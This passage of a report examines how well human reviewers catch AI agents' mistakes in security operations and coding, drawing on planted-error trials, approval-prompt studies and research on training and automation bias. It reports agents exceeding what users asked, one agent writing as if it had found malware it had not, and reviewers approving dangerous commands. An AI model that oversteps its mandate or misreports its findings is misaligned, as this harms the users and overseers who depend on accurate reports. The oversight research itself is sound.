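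A team also can't save its reviewers' time by telling the agent to check itself. One design that reviewed its own verdicts corrected 16 wrong ones but changed 79 right ones to wrong. Another, which asked itself checking questions, corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. Review worked better when a separate agent did it. In the researchers' own system, the agent that made the final decision corrected 31 wrong proposals and changed no right ones to wrong.

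### Whether agents free the time for checking them

The usual answer is that AI frees up the time oversight needs. In the 2026 Prophet survey, 72 percent of respondents who run AI said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. The model by Casoria and colleagues helps show when such savings are real.

Let *m* be the minutes an analyst needs to handle an alert by hand, *c* the minutes needed to work with the agent and check its result, and *e* the share of results that are wrong. In the model's more cautious version, the analyst discovers an error only at the end of the check and then redoes the whole job. The average time per alert is *c* + *e* × *m*, so the agent saves time only if

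*c* < (1 − *e*) × *m*

Casoria and colleagues set *c* at 75 percent of *m* because published studies of security work report time savings of 22 to 30 percent. For a 20-minute alert, *c* is 15 minutes. If 8 percent of results are wrong, the average time per alert is 15 + (0.08 × 20) = 16.6 minutes, a saving of 17 percent. If a quarter are wrong, there is no saving. The averages may also hide differences between analysts. In one trial the paper cites, experts were about 26 percent slower with AI on a response task.

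The paper finds that most configurations are unprofitable once the cost of the technology is included. This result may not hold for current agents, because the paper's accuracy figures come mainly from multiple-choice tests of security knowledge, many of them taken by models that are now obsolete. Its comparison of what drives savings is more useful. With the most accurate models and little uncertainty, a SOC could safely spend about 10 percent of its analysts' labor cost on introducing AI. If analysts could recognize every error immediately, that would rise to 20 percent. If correct results needed no analyst time, it would rise to 80 or 90 percent. Most of the financial benefit therefore comes from removing analyst time, including time spent checking. A manager who budgets for those savings and also promises full review is counting the same hours as both saved and spent on checking.

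The model assumes that analysts catch and redo every wrong result. If they caught only half, they would redo fewer alerts and the average would fall from 16.6 to 15.8 minutes. Careless review therefore makes an agent look more efficient, so time saved isn't evidence that a team has enough time for oversight. Missed errors can lead to costly breaches later. The paper estimates that a fully automated SOC using its most accurate model would lose money if undetected errors led to more than about one breach every seven years, at an average cost of $10.22 million per breach.

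An agent can also investigate alerts that nobody looked at before, and the model leaves out the work of checking those verdicts. Suppose a team receives 100 alerts a day and used to investigate 72 of them, the average share in the 2026 Prophet survey, at 20 minutes each, for a total of 1,440 minutes. If the agent now investigates all 100 and analysts spend an average of 16.6 minutes checking each result, they need 1,660 minutes. The team is probably better protected, since someone now looks at the other 28 alerts, but it has 220 more minutes of work a day, even though each alert takes less time.

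If *f* is the share of alerts the team used to investigate, the agent saves time overall only when *c* < (*f* − *e*) × *m*. With the same 8 percent error rate, this team would have to complete each check in under 12.8 minutes. A team that used to investigate 37 percent of alerts, as in the Ponemon study, would have to complete each check in under 5.8 minutes.

Teams have other uses for any hours that do become free. Respondents to the Prophet survey expected analysts to move to threat hunting, incident response and writing better detection rules. This work is valuable, but it doesn't add time for checking the agent.

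### Who answers for errors nobody reviewed

Only half of ISC2's respondents said their organization holds human decision-makers accountable when an AI recommendation leads to a wrong outcome. Another 10 percent said accountability was ambiguous, and 8 percent said no one clearly owned the outcome. Just over 10 percent had not yet encountered such an outcome. ISC2 infers that the other 89 percent have, but that figure may be too high, since people could describe their employer's policy without having seen it applied.

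*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations, mostly in Western Europe. One chief information security officer asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor is responsible when a model makes a mistake. Participants thought that time pressure leads analysts to accept a model's output, and that analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI system. A SOC manager expected people to skip a review once because the tool had been working well, then skip it again, until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing. These are opinions and predictions, though a few participants admitted that they don't always verify output themselves.

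In the sampling example, an average of 4.5 of the five errors a day are in actions that nobody opened. Reviewers see the other 0.5 and miss half of them, or 0.25 a day. An employer can reasonably ask an analyst about errors they reviewed and missed. The 4.5 errors in unopened actions follow from the decision to review 10 percent of actions, and whoever made that decision should answer for them.

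## How often reviewers catch an agent's mistakes

The sampling example assumed that reviewers notice half of the errors in the actions they open. In four recent experiments, researchers planted errors, and catch rates ranged from 14 to about 60 percent. Only one experiment tested security analysts. There isn't much other evidence. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and found that researchers had paid far less attention to verifying results than to collecting and analyzing information.

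### Microsoft's trial with security analysts

In the experiment closest to SOC work, Bono tested Microsoft's agent for triaging emails that employees report as suspicious. He took a random sample of 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, and expert graders judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted mistakes for reviewers to catch. He reversed some of the agent's verdicts, creating ten false negatives and five false positives, and attached a plausible explanation to each. For example, he gave a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 the explanation for a harmless Microsoft 365 email.

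Bono then asked 167 external security analysts to classify 25 emails each. A queue contained 19 harmless and four malicious emails with correct verdicts, plus one false negative and one false positive. Analysts could open a folder with screenshots, the email's text, its links and its attachments before they decided. He assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
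- The Aware group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had judged malicious at the front of the queue. Bono told them that about 80 percent of its "malicious" verdicts and 95 percent of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
- The Blind group (59) got the same order as the Aware group but no verdicts and no mention of AI.

| Type of email | Aware group judged it correctly | Control group judged it correctly | Statistically significant difference? |
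|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | 88% | 82% | No |
| Harmless, agent right | 86% | 65% | Yes |
| Malicious, agent wrong (false negative) | 54% | 83% | Yes |
| Harmless, agent wrong (false positive) | 46% | 52% | No |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46 percent of its false negatives, while the control group missed 17 percent of the same emails. Analysts who saw the verdicts also missed 54 percent of the agent's false positives, compared with 48 percent for the control group.

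Each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind, so 46 percent is about 26 people out of 56, and 17 percent is about nine out of 52. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for this 29-point gap runs from 12 to 46 points, so the verdicts' effect on false negatives is very unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. For false positives, the interval runs from 13 points in the Aware group's favor to 24 points against it, so a sizable effect is possible there too.

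Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. That conclusion is reasonable because the Aware group also spent about 50 percent longer on malicious emails than the control group did. Both groups still missed about half of the false positives.

The verdicts also helped analysts. The control group wrongly called 35 percent of ordinary harmless emails malicious, compared with 14 percent for the Aware group. People who saw a verdict tended to agree with it, which made them more accurate when the agent was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

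The payment scheme encouraged analysts to agree with the verdicts they reviewed. They earned one point for a correct "not malicious" answer and four for a correct "malicious" one, and their pay depended on both points and speed. An analyst who trusted the stated accuracy and didn't open the email would earn an average of 0.95 points by agreeing with a "not malicious" verdict and 0.2 points (0.05 × 4) by rejecting it. A SOC that judges its analysts by how many tickets they close creates a similar incentive.

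Some of the gap may come from the order of the emails rather than the verdicts. Analysts in the Aware group always reached the false negative among the last 20 emails, while the control group could see it anywhere in the queue. The Blind group worked in the same order as the Aware group, so its results could help separate the effect of order from that of the verdicts, but the paper's table of these error rates omits that group.

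### Whether analysts should see the emails an agent closes

Bono defends a "resolve-benign" protocol, in which the agent closes the emails it judges harmless. In the trial, however, the Aware group reviewed all 25 emails, so Bono estimated the protocol's performance afterwards by combining the analysts' answers on the emails the agent had flagged with the agent's verdicts on the rest.

Bono's own figures can be used to test his claim that analysts would add little protection by also reviewing the rest. The calculation uses the agent's precision (the share of emails flagged as malicious that really are) and its recall (the share of malicious emails that it flags). Bono set both to 80 percent in the experiment, close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples.

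Suppose employees report 1,000 emails and 200 are malicious. The agent flags 160 of the 200 and, at 80 percent precision, also flags 40 harmless emails. It judges the other 800 harmless, but 40 of those are malicious.

Review time matters too, but the paper labels its times per email in seconds when they must be in minutes. The Aware group averaged 2.8 per malicious email, 1.8 per harmless email and 50.5 for the whole queue. All three figures use the same unit, since five malicious and 20 harmless emails come to (5 × 2.8) + (20 × 1.8) = 50. If that unit were seconds, analysts would have opened the folder, examined the files and decided in about two seconds per email.

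| For the 800 emails the agent judged harmless | Analysts see its verdicts | Analysts work unaided | Agent closes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks found, out of 40 | About 22 | About 33 | 0 |
| Harmless emails wrongly called malicious, out of 760 | About 106 | About 266 | 0 |
| Review time | About 24 hours | About 32 hours | None |
| Review time per attack found | About 67 minutes | About 58 minutes | Not applicable |

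By comparison, reviewing the 200 flagged emails at 2.8 minutes each would take about nine hours and confirm 141 attacks, or one every four minutes. Bono is right that analysts should start with those. But reviewing the rest as well would raise the number found from 141 to about 162 of the 200 attacks, which is more than a little. If 1,000 emails arrive in a week, the extra 24 hours would take 12 percent of the time of the eight-analyst team in the earlier example. A manager has to decide whether finding one more phishing email is worth about an hour of an analyst's time, plus the work of clearing up the false alarms.

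How many missed attacks analysts find depends heavily on the agent's recall, the share of attacks it flags. If recall were 99 percent, only two attacks would be left among the emails the agent closed, and analysts could expect to find one of them in about a day of review. The agent's perfect score on the 93 emails doesn't show that its recall is that high, because only 11 of them were malicious. An agent with 76 percent recall would catch all 11 about one time in twenty.

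Bono's headline result, that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, doesn't settle the question either. It assumes the perfect score. With precision and recall at 80 percent and a fifth of the emails malicious, the factor falls to 3.1. About four-fifths of the gain comes from not reviewing the emails the agent closed. The formula for analysts who use the agent is, in words:

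attacks found per minute = precision × share of flagged attacks that analysts confirm ÷ minutes per flagged email

Recall doesn't appear in it. An agent that flagged only one attack in ten, with the same precision, would score just as well.

When the agent was 80 percent accurate, the protocol group found 70 percent of attacks and the control group found 79 percent. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono estimates that recall, the share of attacks found, was four points lower with the protocol. The difference isn't statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the time savings did not reduce protection. But a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss. In one of the paper's research questions, Bono also appears to treat a change in recall of up to three points either way as acceptable, and the estimated loss is slightly larger.

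Analysts missed 46 percent of false negatives, which supports the arrangement that Microsoft had already built into the product. Bono made sure the fake explanations for the planted errors didn't obviously conflict with the emails, so the explanations that come with real mistakes might be easier to recognize as wrong.

Microsoft has since extended the same agent, in preview, to some identity and cloud alerts. These include password spraying, in which an attacker tries common passwords on many accounts, and possible reverse shells, which give an attacker remote control of a machine. The agent also closes these alerts if it judges them false alarms. Bono tested only emails, so there is no comparable measurement of what analysts would have caught among these closed alerts. The agent records its reasons for every verdict, so a team can check a sample of them.

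### Approval prompts in programming

People did much worse in a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace most approval prompts in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured.

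Human reviewers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that reviewers approved, while reviewers refused only six that the check allowed. Both stopped the same 137 commands.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
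| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers therefore caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5 percent, which would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. If they had done as well on those 116 as on the whole set, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the check missed were evidently harder for people too, so a person adds less as a second safeguard than you would expect from the two separate catch rates.

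Claude Code would lose those six catches in this test if people no longer saw the commands that the check allows. In Microsoft's similar trial with emails, analysts caught 54 percent of the attacks that the agent had missed. The most obvious difference is that the analysts only had to judge emails, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a programming task when the prompts interrupted them.

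Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, although the vendor didn't say in its announcement whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. People who reach 50 prompts quickly may also be quick to approve. Fatigue within the session can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because about five in six did so even near the start.

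Some of the programmers may not have cared, because they were working in a test environment where a destructive command would not have harmed them. They might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. On the other hand, the dangerous commands were obvious, and an agent's real mistakes are often harder to recognize.

The automated check's 89 percent may be optimistic for the same reason. In March, Anthropic's engineers tested an earlier version on 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed about nine of them (17 percent). The engineers wrote that auto mode would arguably be a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. A reviewer who refuses everything catches every error, so a catch rate means little without the rate of wrongly blocked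 actions, which the August announcement doesn't give for either the check or the testers.

Anthropic's records of real use suggest the same pattern but are harder to interpret. Users refuse 3 percent of approval prompts and 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Users may well scrutinize plans more closely, but plans also contain more to object to. If users had a 3 percent chance of objecting to each step, they would reject 39 percent of 16-step plans without paying any extra attention (1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39). Both figures are override rates, so they don't show what share of the mistakes users caught.

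Many users let the agent act without reviewing every action. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts, and 62 percent of users have either tried that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands. Users can't catch a mistake at the approval stage if no prompt shows it to them.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different work. In a blog post about Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison writes that he is convinced constant approval requests don't make people behave safely. He also points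 out that the check would still have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6 percent of those, spending about eight seconds on each decision. They blocked a public post about the user's trip 79 percent of the time but an unrequested call to the airport only 12 percent of the time, perhaps because the call seemed helpful.

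Yan's study was independently funded and preregistered, meaning Yan committed to the analysis before collecting the main data. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Participants had no task other than supervising the assistant, there were only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were wrong. Any of these conditions could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

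### Errors that give no warning

The most serious mistake in triage is a wrongly closed alert, which is harder to spot than a dangerous command because it looks like every other closed alert. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied similarly hard-to-spot errors in programming. They work at the National University of Singapore and the MIT Media Lab and, unlike Bono and Anthropic, weren't testing their employer's product.

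Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a visible defect, which made the automatic checks fail with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

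Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent). The paper reports that they readily identified the visible defects but gives no percentage for those. Part of the difference is due to the study design, because participants could not move on until the checks passed.

Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory step in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness doesn't explain most of the misses. Much of that checking could not have revealed the defect. For example, one task was to add up a gym member's charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

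In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognized the defect in 30 of those tasks and fixed it in 26. They fixed it in only two of the other 36 tasks. Participants who had the right evidence usually understood it, so most of the difficulty was in knowing what to test.

An analyst who rereads the agent's report, or asks the agent whether it is sure, is doing the equivalent of running the supplied example again. Neither check will show that the agent searched the wrong log. A useful test would be to search another log that should contain a trace of any attack. That takes knowledge of how attacks work and what each log records, so this study gives some support to ISC2 and SANS's view that reviewers need investigative skill.

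Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught the silent defect. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Time spent was a better indicator, at 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of that difference is the time it takes to repair the code after finding the defect, so it doesn't show that slower reviews would catch twice as many defects.

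A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. In triage, an analyst might see hundreds of correct verdicts between errors, so if the result holds up, the extra care would probably fade before the next error.

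The catch rate also varied widely with the defect. Nine of 12 participants caught the error with refunds, but one of 12 caught an error that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking. A different set of six tasks might have produced an overall rate of 20 percent or 60 percent. The same caution applies to every study here, since each measured how often people caught the particular errors its researchers chose.

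### A benchmark that didn't test error detection

In October, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) published a benchmark with Dropzone AI, which sells an AI system for investigating alerts. In the benchmark, 148 people with varying SOC and incident response experience were randomly assigned to work with or without Dropzone's product. They investigated two alerts, one about access to an Amazon cloud storage bucket and one about failed logins to Microsoft's identity service.

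In the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), 97 percent of analysts using AI correctly decided whether a storage alert needed further action, compared with 68 percent of those working manually. For a login alert, the figures were 85 and 63 percent. The AI-assisted group also finished 45 to 61 percent faster. This is evidence that an AI system can help analysts reach the right answer, at least on these two alerts.

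The benchmark isn't evidence that participants can tell when the AI is wrong. It measured accuracy, speed, completeness and level of detail, along with participants' opinions. The Alliance doesn't mention planting errors or list the AI's own mistakes in its results. If the AI was right about both alerts, someone who copied its conclusions would have scored as well as someone who checked every one. On the login alert, 15 percent of the AI-assisted group were wrong, but the published figures don't show whether they accepted a wrong answer from the AI or rejected a correct one.

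Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) cites the confidence ratings, which averaged 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4 in both groups, as evidence against overreliance. That doesn't follow, because the ratings are a poor indicator of accuracy. The manual group was just as confident despite being wrong about a third of the time, and programmers in the Singapore study were also confident about defects they had missed. The Alliance says that Dropzone, a corporate member, supported the project but had no influence on its content. A follow-up could test for overreliance fairly cheaply by giving participants an investigation in which the AI had reached the wrong conclusion.

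### Applying the results to a SOC

The four experiments with planted errors differ in who did the checking, what they checked and how common the errors were.

| Study | Reviewers | Planted error | How common it was | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | 56 security analysts | Phishing email marked harmless | 1 of 20 "not malicious" verdicts | 54% |
| Bono | 56 security analysts | Harmless email marked malicious | 1 of 5 "malicious" verdicts | 46% |
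| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Clearly dangerous command | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people from outside software | Action the user had not asked for | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with Python skills | Defect that passed the checks | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |

Bono's 54 percent is the best available estimate for triage, because his participants were analysts who classified real emails, but it is probably too high for a working SOC. Analysts in the trial knew to expect about one error among the 20 "not malicious" verdicts. On a live queue with a good agent, missed attacks would be much rarer, and analysts would be checking alerts for a whole shift instead of 50 minutes. Other features of real work could raise the rate, because analysts know their own network, can ask a colleague, and work with people whom a missed attack would affect.

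The university SOC shows the value of that knowledge, but its data don't give a catch rate. Analysts and the Companion flatly disagreed on seven tickets, only one of which involved a clear error. That ticket began with an alert about a computer contacting a harmless address-lookup service. Some password-stealing programs use such services, so the alert included a link about one of them as background. The Companion wrote its report as if it had found that program on the computer, even though its own search had found no matching activity there. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

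Banstola and colleagues take the analysts' catches as a sign of vigilance. But the researchers planted no errors, so a mistake made by both the agent and the analyst would have looked like agreement. None of the seven disagreements was about an alert that the Companion had called harmless. The Companion may have missed no attacks, or the analysts may have too readily accepted its verdicts that alerts were harmless, as Bono's analysts did.

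A team that plans its reviews around a 50 percent catch rate should therefore work out what happens if the rate is lower. The team in the sampling example reviewed a tenth of its agent's actions, and those contained one error every two days on average. At Bono's 54 percent catch rate, the team would find an error about every four days. If its reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, it would find one about every 15 days, and the agent would make about 74 errors across all its actions in that time.

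The team could also plant errors to measure how often it catches the agent's mistakes. Its eight analysts would need to review at least 96 planted errors in total, or 12 each, to estimate a rate near 50 percent to within ten percentage points. The planted errors should include attacks that the agent has wrongly dismissed, because seeing the agent's verdict did the most harm on those in Microsoft's trial.

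## Whether training makes people better at checking

If a team plants errors and its reviewers miss most of them, it will probably think of training first. Training could teach analysts the common ways agents fail, such as inventing a web address or searching the wrong hour of logs. It could also get them into the habit of looking for evidence the agent didn't supply, and help them stay attentive through hundreds of correct verdicts. Attentiveness is probably the hardest of these to teach, since an analyst who knows every common failure can still approve a wrong verdict at the end of a night shift.

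No published trial appears to have trained security analysts to catch an agent's mistakes and then measured whether they caught more. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* comes closest in setting, with participants working through simulated SOC scenarios using an AI triage tool. Small details, such as how the tool phrased its explanations, affected how much they relied on it, but the study examined the tool's design, not training. The evidence on training comes from students running a simulated spacecraft, airport staff searching X-ray images, military cadets identifying aircraft and healthcare employees receiving fake phishing emails, so applying it to a SOC takes some guesswork.

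### Telling people that automation fails

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the best-known review of the older research, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. It compares experiments on people who monitored automated systems or took advice from them. People relied on the automation too much mainly when they had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed for their attention. Both experts and beginners did this.

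Training might still reduce the bias even if it doesn't prevent it. Instructions alone seem to have little effect. Bono told his analysts how often the agent was wrong, and they still accepted nearly half of its false negatives.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes a more recent experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably. A course could change people's attitudes but can't do much to reduce the effort. The report lists AI literacy teaching and "reliance drills", which test whether employees depend too much on an AI system, among proposed remedies. It gives no measured effect for either and describes their usefulness as heavily dependent on context.

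Phishing training is widely used but can achieve little. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organization over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to receive different kinds of training, or none, after falling for a fake email. The failure rate was less than two percentage points lower among trained employees than among untrained ones.

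The researchers also found no significant link between how recently employees had taken the annual security course and whether they fell for the emails. If the course had worked and then worn off, people who had just taken it should have done best, so it more likely had little effect to begin with.

Most employees in the phishing training trial spent very little time on the material, and spotting phishing wasn't their job. Analysts who practice for an hour on realistic cases might gain much more. But the trial is a good reason not to count course completions as evidence of skill.

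### Letting people experience failures

Experiencing failures improves checking more than warnings do, at least in the laboratory. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading took a mouse click and disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers could measure checking by counting clicks.

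All the students learned to find faults by hand, and the researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail. During one group's training, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults, and the experimenter afterwards told that group how many faults they had detected. The other group saw the aid work perfectly. Both groups then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid handled nine faults correctly and did not report the tenth.

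Of the students who had only been warned, 80 percent (about eight of ten) overlooked that fault, compared with 18 percent (about two of 11) of those who had experienced failures. The analysis included 23 students, so the true size of the effect is very uncertain.

When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the difference had almost vanished, at 22 versus 18 percent. By then the students in the warned group had experienced a failure. SOC analysts rarely get that experience, because a wrongly closed alert may never come up again. Training that plants errors and then reveals them can provide it.

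However, practice with missed alarms did not make the students more suspicious of diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 74 percent of them accepted it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch for missed alarms. An analyst who has practiced only on reports with invented findings may therefore be no better at noticing an attack that the agent dismissed.

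Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested how long the effect lasts, using the same simulation with 88 students. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After correctly diagnosing five or 20 further faults, it gave every student a wrong diagnosis. That last diagnosis misled two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier failure (4.5 percent) and nine of the 44 who had not (20 percent). A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is 3 to 29 percentage points.

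The students in the longer sessions worked for two hours. Those who experienced a failure early on opened 97 percent of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92 percent for the others. This difference lasted to the end, even though the first group's trust in the aid partly recovered. Two hours is too short to show whether the habit of checking would last over a weekend or through six months of mostly correct verdicts.

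Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had opened all of them, but four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw. A SOC manager who looks at which logs an analyst opened could easily mistake this for careful review.

### The West Point comparison

Some evidence suggests that a broader education might help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a May 2025 survey in which 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point were asked to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. After answering, a cadet usually received a recommendation from what the survey described as an AI system or a human analyst. The recommendation was sometimes wrong, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702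 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a correct answer to follow wrong AI advice, share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate of following wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
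| Accuracy in practice rounds, before any advice | 77% | 52% |

The adjusted rates are higher mainly because they exclude trials in which the advice was correct. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. They were just as likely as the public to reject good advice, so whatever protected them from wrong advice didn't help them recognize good advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students, and fewer than half of the 529 invited took part. The two surveys were also three years apart, and many people used an AI chatbot for the first time in that time.

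The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation. There were only two possible answers, so 52 percent is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to insist on an answer when an AI system disagrees. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, and the adjustment couldn't cover motivation or the year of the survey.

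In the same analysis, people's knowledge and experience of AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. If education at West Point does protect cadets, knowledge of AI may not be the reason. The academy could check this by randomly choosing which cadets take an AI course first, then giving all cadets the aircraft test before the rest take the course.

### Staying alert when errors are rare

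People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they know what to look for. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. Professional radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who rarely find anything inspect fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there and become less willing to report a target.

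People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, which included forcing people to respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only one increased detection of rare targets. It interrupted the task with bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers, but it also increased false alarms.

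Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a version that would fit more easily into real work. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10 percent of the displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with a T into the 250 ordinary ones, and pointed out the T after each answer, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

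In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. In another experiment, where four-fifths of the planted targets were one letter, detection of that letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent, while detection of the rarer letter did not reliably improve. Bahner and colleagues found that training had a similarly narrow effect on a very different task.

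Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend telling people the right answer, because students who got feedback found 75 percent of targets overall, compared with 68 percent for those who didn't. But the gap did not differ reliably between the parts of the experiment with and without planted targets, so the feedback may not have caused it.

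If planted targets work by making errors seem more common, the benefit may fade once the planting stops. None of these experiments tested that. One display in six was a plant, and a SOC that used the same rate would spend a sixth of its reviews on invented cases. Letters are also much easier to judge than agents' verdicts, yet eye tracking showed that students sometimes looked straight at a target and failed to recognize it. Planting did not reliably reduce these misses, though it did reduce the ones in which students never looked at the target. An analyst may have a wrongly dismissed attack on the screen and still need ten minutes of log searches to recognize it.

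Planting also has competition. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

### What airports do about it

Reviewers may miss things because of limited attention rather than lack of knowledge, in which case training treats the wrong problem. Anthropic's testers could tell without a course that the planted commands were dangerous, but most of them approved one anyway. Four of the students in the spacecraft experiment looked at the right readings without taking them in. If these people are typical, a course would not change how much analysts catch. It might even do harm, because an employer could use an analyst's training certificate to blame them after a breach.

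Airports have the same problem, and instead of relying on a course, many test screeners on the job with threat image projection. The system inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of real luggage. The screener has to respond as if the threat were real, and then learns that it was a test. The system records the share of planted threats each person detects. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before returning to work. At the European airport they studied, screeners detected 88 percent of the planted images on average.

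This approach doesn't require anyone to know why a screener missed something. Poor skill and inattention both lower the score, and a screener who fails can't work at the X-ray machine until they pass. Skill still matters because objects look unfamiliar on an X-ray. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that screeners need initial and repeated practice to reach and keep a high detection rate.

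The score is a good measure of detection only if the planted images are realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, and an estimated 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent among threats projected onto loose items in a tray. Screeners may learn to recognize the fakes, which would raise their scores without making passengers safer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 percent among baggage screeners. That figure and the 88 percent detection rate come from very different tests, but the contrast is a good reason not to rely on planted images alone.

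There is also no strong public evidence that the system improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research showing higher detection at airports that adopted it, but those airports may have differed in other ways, and authorities keep the performance data secret.

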